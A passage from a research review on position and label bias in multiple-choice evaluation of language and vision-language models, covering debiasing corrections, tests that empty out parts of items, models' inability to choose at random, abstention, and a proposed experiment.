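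Flips were most common when the two leading options had similar probabilities, which suggests that order matters most on difficult items. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas, 2025) introduces a benchmark to study this. Each of its 63,894 items asks which of four descriptions matches an image of, for example, a bird, a dog or an aircraft.

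They controlled the difficulty by changing the wrong options. For an image of a yellow-headed blackbird, the wrong options describe things such as vehicles and food in the easy version, other birds in the medium version and very similar blackbirds in the hard version. To check the levels, they used a model that scores how similar two texts are. For birds described without their names, the average similarity between right and wrong options was 0.22 at the easy level, 0.43 at medium and 0.85 at hard. LLaVA-v1.5-13B's accuracy on these items was 100%, 91.8% and 37.5%, respectively.

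To separate token bias from position bias, Atabuzzaman and colleagues listed the labels both as A, B, C, D and as D, C, B, A. On the easy bird items, LLaVA's choices were balanced. On the hard ones, it chose "A" nearly three times as often as "A" was correct, whether that label came first or last, so this was mainly token bias. With numbers as labels, it favoured "1" in both orders. InternVL2.5-8B had a much weaker preference for "A".

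Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results are harder to interpret. With the labels reversed, it chose D, which was then listed first, far too often on the hard items. The study's text gives C as the model's favourite under the usual labels, but a figure caption gives A. Only A would fit a simple preference for the first option. Reversing the labels also cut the model's accuracy on medium aircraft items from 98.0% to 43.1%. The unfamiliar list seems to have disrupted its answers, so its results with reversed labels may not reflect only the preferences it has on ordinary items.

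Selection bias clearly becomes more visible on harder items. Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that it intensifies, but the underlying preference may not be any stronger. Suppose a model always favours A over C by three to one, and the correct text is at C. The model chooses C if the content favours that text by fifty to one, but A if the content favours it by only two to one. If a model answers every item correctly, its choices can't reveal a preference, however strong its prior is. Estimating PriDe's prior separately on the easy and hard items would help to show whether the preference changes.

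### One estimate from empty prompts and one from real items

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also developed a correction that combines the two approaches to measuring bias. For one estimate, they give the model several templates with no meaningful content, similar to the null prompts of random letters. They put the options in random order and average the probability of each ID. For the other estimate, they run the model on a random 10% of the real items and average the probabilities in the same way. They subtract the mean from each list of four averages, so that its entries add up to zero, then average the two lists to get a bias vector B.

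The correction applies to the model's logits L, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities:

L′ = L − aB, where a = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(c − 2)).

Here c is the gap between the highest logit and the average logit, a simple measure of confidence. An uncertain answer gets a larger correction than a confident one.

The correction is still small. Suppose both estimates give A an average of 55% and every other ID 15%. B is then 0.30 for A and −0.10 for the others. For an answer with c = 2, a is 0.5, so A loses 0.15 and the others gain 0.05. This lowers the odds of A against any other option by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.2. Dividing the probabilities by the same averages, as PriDe does with its prior, would lower those odds by a factor of 3.7.

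LLaVA's accuracy nevertheless rose by as much as 21 points, from 45.0% to 66.3% on medium dog items with the breed names included. With the default settings, the method can change the odds between two options by a factor of at most 2.4, so many of the model's wrong answers must have been no more than 2.4 times as probable as the correct ones. LLaVA's accuracy didn't change on hard aircraft items with names. The accuracy of the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed by between −0.7 and +1.8 points.

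The study reports these results only for the combined vector, not for either estimate alone, so readers can't tell whether the empty templates improved the correction or whether the real items alone would have done as well. It also doesn't report whether the two estimates favoured the same IDs.

The estimate from real items has the same weakness as batch calibration, because each sampled item appears in only one order. A perfect model's average probabilities would match the share of correct answers at each ID in the sample. In the benchmark's easy aircraft set, A is correct for 21 of the 70 questions, B for 20, C for 18 and D for 11. Random placement often produces a split this uneven, but it would make a perfect model seem biased against D. Small samples make this worse. The researchers tested five images per class, so 10% of this set would be 35 items, and even with a balanced key, the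 share of correct answers at each ID would typically be about seven percentage points away from 25%.

Reordering the sampled items would fix this. Ok and colleagues calculated a similar average over every rotation of each sampled item, so the correct answer appeared equally often in each position. Dividing by this average narrowed the accuracy range to 8.2 points, slightly narrower than PriDe's 9.6.

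### How large the preference is in newer models

Most of these results come from models released between 2023 and 2025. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured newer models by placing every correct MMLU answer under A, B, C and D in turn. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst accuracy across the four positions. For comparison, the gap for direct answers in 2023 was 27.0 points for llama-30B and 13.3 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

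| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model's results support this, but the pattern among the others is weak. When answering directly, DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B. Asking for reasoning helped more consistently, although not with GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy also became more even in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.

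The gaps were often larger in other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 points in Arabic, while DeepSeek-V4's stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages tested. In a separate task, the models had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, and moving that document changed their accuracy by about four points on average.

Ok and colleagues tested three even newer OpenAI models on 535 MMLU items. Closed models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers also asked each question twice in the same order.

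| Model | Answers that differ when the order is repeated | Answers that differ when the order changes | Spread of answers over the four IDs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 0.30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 0.38 |

Changing the order of the options made a clear difference beyond ordinary randomness only for GPT-6 Luna. None of the three models had a detectable preference for any letter. Without the repeated questions, Luna's changes of answer could easily have looked like strong order effects.

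However, MMLU is now easy for such models, and a preference is hard to detect on questions a model gets right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, showed a strong position preference on the Ukrainian law items without their questions. An even result on an easy test may therefore be weak evidence of how a model answers when it is unsure.

### Reordering compared with removal

Loginova and colleagues base their claim that BOLD needs much less computation than reordering on a comparison with trying every possible order. BOLD has no such advantage over PriDe with four options, since both methods need three extra runs for each sampled item. PriDe needs fewer runs than BOLD with three options and more with five. Sample size has a larger effect on the total. BOLD's main results use half of each dataset, which brings the total to 2.5 runs per item, compared with 1.15 for PriDe with a 5% sample. With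 ten options, PriDe would need nine extra runs for each sampled item, so removal could take fewer runs than reordering for long lists.

Experimenters can count answers without access to probabilities, whether they empty the items or reorder them, but both corrections require probabilities or an approximation of them. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues approximated the probabilities by generating 100 answers to each prompt, which makes the method far more expensive for closed models.

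Reordering stays much closer to the real test than removal does, because the model still answers a complete question. Its main practical limit is that some options depend on their place in the list. Blanking the option texts avoids this problem, but it gives the model a task that isn't in the real test.

The main results for BOLD include no comparison with PriDe's prior, although it would be easy to check whether the two approaches give the same prior. Atabuzzaman and colleagues had one estimate from empty prompts and another from real items, but averaged them. Ok and colleagues compared two estimates, both from complete items. A direct test would be to calculate both priors on the same sample and check which better predicts the model's accuracy when all the correct answers are moved to one ID, repeating this for each ID. SeViLA would be a good first case, since its preferences on bare lists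 and on complete items differed.

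## What an even or uneven spread of answers shows

Researchers who remove parts of items usually treat an uneven spread of answers as evidence of bias and an even one as reassuring. For example, Loginova and colleagues called SeViLA more robust on NExT-QA because it kept choosing each option about 20% of the time, although 45.8% of its answers with black frames were correct. Either interpretation can be wrong, depending on what the removal left in the item, how the experimenter read the answers, and whether a model with too little information ought to choose at random.

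### What each removal leaves behind

A bare list of IDs comes closest to a neutral item, because without text beside a0, a1, a2 and a3, neither the video nor the question gives a reason to choose one of them. A model that has memorised the answer key could still prefer the correct ID, but its accuracy would then be above chance.

Much more remains when only the image or video is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model fills the gap by averaging over the images it would expect with that question:

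p(answer | question, no image) = the sum over possible images of p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question).

Suppose the question asks for the colour of a school bus, and the model estimates that the bus is yellow in 80% of such pictures and white in the rest. It will give "yellow" a probability of 80%. Ahmed and colleagues count this answer as a failure if the model presents it as something seen in the picture. As a guess, the answer is sensible, and the probabilities behind it are far from uniform.

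The removal test can still work despite such clues if the option texts are in random order. "Yellow" will then be at a0 about as often as at a3, so a model that follows the clues will still choose each ID about equally often. A strong skew would therefore be evidence of selection bias.

A balanced key balances only the positions of the correct answers, so a model's choices can be uneven even if it has no position bias. Suppose a test lists numerical options from smallest to largest, and the correct one is first, second, third and fourth equally often. A model that can't see the video and expects small numbers will choose the first option nearly every time. The count of chosen IDs will look like position bias, but the model would choose the small number wherever it appeared in the list.

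The table therefore assumes a balanced key and option texts in random order.

| Removed | What remains | What a skew towards one ID would mean | What a score well above chance would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer texts | Context, question, bare IDs | Selection bias | The model remembers the key |
| Context | Question, option texts | Selection bias, perhaps alongside the use of clues | Clues in the text, or memorised answers |
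| Question | Context, option texts | Selection bias, perhaps alongside the use of clues | The context and options point to the answer, or the model guessed the question or memorised the answer |
| Context and question | Option texts | Selection bias, perhaps alongside the use of clues | Clues in the options, a correctly guessed question, or memorised answers |
| All meaningful text, with random strings as options | A list with nothing to choose between | Selection bias on prompts of this kind | No option is correct, so there is no score |
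| All meaningful text, with "N/A" in its place | Label words and a placeholder | A preference for a label, or a sensible reading of the placeholder | No label is correct, so there is no score |

Telling a model to guess does not stop it from using clues. Ovcharov removed the questions from 400 of the Ukrainian law items and told GPT-5.6 that answering them was a guessing task. Its accuracy fell only from 52.4% to 47.9%.

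### One spread, several kinds of model

Take 1,000 four-option items with a balanced key and shuffled texts. Suppose the option with the most words is correct in 60% of them, and a model always chooses that option. The share of its answers that go to any one ID is

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40 × ⅓ = 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

The first term covers the items whose correct answer has that ID, and the second covers those where the longest option has that ID but is wrong. The overall distribution of answers is the same as for random guessing, but the accuracy is 60% instead of 25%.

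A model that always picked the option whose text comes first alphabetically would probably also score about 25% and choose each ID equally often, so accuracy can't distinguish it from a random guesser. An experimenter has to look at individual items instead, for example by rotating each item's options through four orders.

| Hypothetical model | Share of answers at each ID | Accuracy | Items with the same text chosen in all four orders |
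|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Chooses the option with the most words | 25% | 60% | 100% |
| Chooses the first option alphabetically | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Always chooses the second option | 100% at the second, 0% elsewhere | 25% | 0% |

The 1.6% is the chance that four independent guesses land on the same text, 4 × (¼)⁴.

Ovcharov tested models on the filtered law items with the questions removed. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b chose each letter 24 to 26% of the time, a spread at least as even as GPT-5.6's. But its accuracy was 26.7%, about half of GPT-5.6's.

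Accuracy can also mislead when researchers use it to look for position bias. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), small models changed 25 to 30% of their answers to law-school admission questions when the options were shuffled. About as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and the paper interprets the changes as random. But a model with a strong preference for one position would show the same symmetry if the correct answers were spread evenly across positions before and after the shuffle.

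The paper also reports no significant departure from an even spread in how often models chose each letter. This is weak evidence that a model like GPT-5 doesn't favor any letter, because its score of 98.7% on the official test leaves little room for a preference to show.

### Small leads and first tokens

As the flags item showed, always choosing the most probable option can give one option every answer, even if the probabilities are as close as 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. *Beyond Performance* (2024) makes a similar point about answer labels. Average probabilities of 55% for "yes" and 45% for "no" show only a mild bias, but if "yes" is ahead on every question, every answer will be "yes".

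Conversely, a model's answers can be evenly split when its average probabilities are not. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% on half of the items and 45% on the other half. Its average probability for "yes" is 67.5%, yet it answers "yes" exactly half of the time.

A skew that comes from a small lead in probability is weak evidence about complete items. If the first option has a probability of 0.26 and the fourth 0.24, the ratio is about 1.08, so the fourth will overtake the first whenever the content favours it by more than that. A model can therefore choose the same ID on every emptied item even if that preference almost never changes its answer on a complete one. Reporting both the probabilities and the choices would show when this happens.

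The letter probabilities may not match the answer the model goes on to write. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave four small chat models questions from MMLU and told them to reply with a single letter. They used a specially trained classifier to identify the option named in each written answer, then compared it with the most probable letter at the start of the reply.

They also shuffled the options repeatedly and calculated the entropy of the chosen texts. Zero bits means a model always chose the same text, and two bits would mean it chose all four equally often.

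| Model | Items where the two methods disagree | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Where the two methods often disagreed, the written answers were more accurate and depended less on the order of the options. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, they were also less biased than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. The first-token answers did worse partly because Gemma usually began with "Answer:" and the Llama models with a space. Reading a later token for these models helped a little, but the written answers were still more stable.

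These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the problem can be small when a model follows the instruction, as Mistral's results show. But it may be worse on emptied items, because a model is more likely to begin its reply with an objection when the question is missing. Wang and colleagues' classifier had separate categories for refusals, "I do not know" and claims that no option was correct. An experimenter who only ranks the four letters would record all of these replies as choices.

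### Asking for a random choice

Language models choose unevenly even when asked for a random choice. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 picked 42 in 78% of its replies. It picked 7 in 97% of its replies when the range was 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin tosses. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of its replies.

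In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models on RandomBench, a set of 200 tasks that each ask for a random choice between equivalent options. They ran each task 50 times. They sampled replies according to the model's probabilities, so the results can't be explained by software that always picks the most probable one.

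The models still had strong favourites, and these changed with the prompt. GPT-5.1 chose heads in 84% of coin tosses in English but 54% in Chinese. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split its tosses evenly in Spanish but gave the same side every time in Chinese. Replacing the labels A to D with shapes, Greek letters or random codes produced new favourites rather than even choices. An even spread on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model will answer evenly on another.

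It can also be hard to make options equivalent. One task showed four roses in a row, identical except for a blur on the third that was too slight for people to notice casually. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the third rose in 44 of 50 English trials. The researchers attribute this to the blur, but the blurred rose was always third, so a preference for that position could also explain the result.

If models can't choose evenly when asked to do only that, an uneven spread on emptied items is not surprising. It may have the same cause as a preference for the number 42 or for heads in a coin flip, and may have little to do with how a model answers questions it understands.

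### Declining to answer

Good reasoning doesn't require a model with no information to choose at random. If each option is correct equally often, always answering a1 gives the same expected score as random guessing. Random choice may still be a sensible standard of fairness between options.

The case for declining to answer is stronger. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, imagine a student in a history exam who has to say where the artefact in a picture was found, but the picture shows Pikachu. The sensible response is to tell the teacher about the mistake.

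They made questions about images unsolvable in three ways: deleting the correct option, replacing the options with those from another question, or replacing the image with an unrelated one. A model scored a point only if it answered the original version correctly and declined to answer the unsolvable one, so a model that always declined would score zero. The table shows scores when the question didn't mention declining and when it included an extra option for it, such as "None of the above".

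| Model | Correct option deleted | With extra option | Unrelated options | With extra option | Unrelated image | With extra option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.6% | 38.8% | 7.0% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 39.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 53.2% | 29.9% | 56.7% | 22.6% | 53.4% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4V | 49.0% | 50.5% | 61.2% | 65.6% | 62.4% | 61.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 almost never declined to answer unless the prompt gave it a way to do so, which suggests that some forced answers reflect the format of the test. But the extra option did not help every model, and LLaVA-NeXT did much worse with it on two of the three kinds of item. A model may also choose an added option because of its position. SeViLA often chose a blank option at the end of the list even when the item was complete, so choosing the last option does not prove that a model has noticed a problem. The paired scoring helps guard against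 this, and researchers still use it, for example in *Dr. No* (2026), which tests a way to make vision-language models abstain.

Another approach is to train models to decline to answer. When images were missing or wrong, Ahmed and colleagues' method reduced the rate of unsupported answers from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%, depending on the model and training run. But across four training runs, one model also wrongly declined to answer for 3.5 to 25.0% of valid images.

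Supporters of forced choice can reply that a model may decline often and still have a strong preference when it does answer. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested this with social stereotypes in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*. They gave ten open models pairs of options with too little information to justify either, much like asking whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach maths. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a preference for A or B would cancel out. Their parity gap is the percentage of choices for the stereotypical or historically advantaged option minus the percentage for the other.

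The researchers then added "Prefer not to answer" as a third option. On StereoSet, a collection of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, Qwen3.6-35B chose that option 19.6% of the time. The parity gap among its remaining answers was 60.4 points, slightly more than the 57.2 points without the third option. On BBQ, another test of stereotypes, it chose that option 95.3% of the time, and the gap fell from 34.2 to 5.4 points.

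Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the neutral option makes little difference to the underlying preferences. The StereoSet results fit that conclusion, but on BBQ the gap shrank for nine of the ten models. The remaining answers may also come from an unusual set of items, because models don't decline to answer at random.

Telling the models to answer randomly had equally mixed results. On StereoSet, Llama 3.1 70B's parity gap fell only from 61 points to 58.8, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 65 to 2.8. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model answered randomly, because the gap is an average over items. A model that always chose the stereotype on half of the items and always rejected it on the other half would have a gap of zero without choosing randomly on any of them.

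Forcing a model to choose is still the right way to study scores on tests that also require a choice. But it is much weaker evidence that the model is unreasonable, because the prompt rules out the most reasonable reply.

### How people guess

People don't choose evenly either, at least with numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares language models with an account of human number choice by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka. They argued that people asked to name a number look for one that seems spontaneous. They conjectured that this rules out the ends of the range, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of 3, which leaves only 7 in the range from 1 to 10.

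Chat-tuned models also choose 7 most often from the range 1 to 10, and they tend to avoid the first option, the last option and round numbers. Models without this tuning choose more evenly. Where the study could compare specific numbers, people and models agreed only for the range from 1 to 10, so there is only limited support for the idea that tuning passes on human habits.

This is only indirect evidence about where people would guess on an emptied item, because a list of four answers is not a range of numbers. If people avoided the ends of the list, they would favour the second and third options. Video-LLaVA's preference for a1 on bare lists would fit that pattern, but SeViLA's preference for the last option would not. The serial position effect that Jeong and colleagues mention is a poor guide here, because it concerns memory, and anyone answering a short question can see the whole list.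 Two of their models also chose middle positions relatively often when there were five options.

People can use leftover clues too. *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets* (2021) gives the example of someone guessing a word's usual meaning without seeing the sentence it came from. Its measure of how much a partial input gives away works like the mirage score minus chance. Researchers could apply it to people as well as models, which would be a useful check on a removal test. If people also beat chance, an experimenter can't fault a model for having a reason to prefer some options. Ovcharov did not test human readers on the law items that gave so much away to GPT-5.6.

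### Whether the preference affects complete items

If a model's habit on emptied items is harmless in itself, it matters only if it also changes the model's answers to complete items. SeViLA preferred the last ID on bare lists but not on complete Video-MME items.

Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, made a more systematic comparison using Laya, a small model that scores all the options in one pass instead of writing an answer. To measure Laya's preference without the influence of content, they gave every option the same description. They also asked it 270 complete questions with twelve options each, in 24 random orders, and repeated both tests on retrained versions. The third column of the table shows how much accuracy varied with the position of the correct answer.

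| Version of Laya | Most likely position ÷ least likely, identical options | Variation in accuracy, complete questions | Questions whose answer changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 | 10.1 points | 35.2% |
| Developers' retrained version | 2.7 | 5.1 points | 26.3% |
| Retrained, options in fixed order | 1.4 | 4.5 points | 13.0% |
| Retrained, options shuffled | 2.2 | 1.4 points | 10.7% |
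| Retrained, order hidden from the encoder | 1.2 | 0.0 points | 0.0% |

The two measures broadly agree, which somewhat supports the idea that preferences carry over. But they differ on the effect of shuffling. The version trained on shuffled options had a stronger preference than the fixed-order version when the options were identical, and a much weaker one on complete questions.

The disagreement between the two measures was larger with five options. Training on shuffled options reduced the share of complete questions whose answer changed with the order from 33.0% to 4.3%. This improvement did not show up in the test with identical options, where the preference rose slightly, from 5.8 to 6.7 percentage points away from an even spread.

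A simple account in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) may explain how both results can be true. In this account, position bias adds a bonus to the score of an option in a favoured place, so the order changes the answer only when the better option's lead on content is smaller than the bonus. On Khan and L's five-option questions, retraining raised accuracy from 61.9% to 96.9%. The retraining probably gave the correct options much larger leads, so a similar bonus changed far fewer answers.

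Other results fit this account. Laya's answers changed with the order on 53.9% of the third of questions where it was least confident, but on only 7.6% of the third where it was most confident. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best image for each of 300 prompts with a cultural setting and did only slightly better than random selection. It chose the first image 44.8% of the time, when an even spread would have been 27.8%, and its choice changed with the order on 54.0% of the prompts. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that their models chose the correct option when the prompt contained enough information, whether or not they had to compare two groups.

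Loginova and colleagues found no consistent relation between a video model's confidence and its bias, so their results are harder to explain this way. The size of the bonus may also vary with the form of the item, as SeViLA's preferences did.

An experiment could test this directly by using emptied items to predict individual answers:

1. Take a set of difficult items, put the option texts in random order, and divide the items into two halves.
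2. With the first half, measure the model's preference separately for each kind of removal and for identical options. Record the probabilities as well as the choices.
3. Measure the preference on the complete versions of the same items by rotating their options, as PriDe does.
4. Run the complete items in the second half in every order. Use one set of orders to estimate how strongly the model favours each text, and keep the others for testing.
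5. For the remaining orders, predict which option the model will choose by combining the strength of each text with each measured preference in turn. Make another set of predictions that assumes no preference.

If an estimate of the model's preference from emptied items predicts its answers about as well as an estimate from complete items, the preference carries over to complete items. If the estimate predicts them no better than assuming no preference, it describes only how the model responds to emptied items and gives no basis for correcting its other answers.
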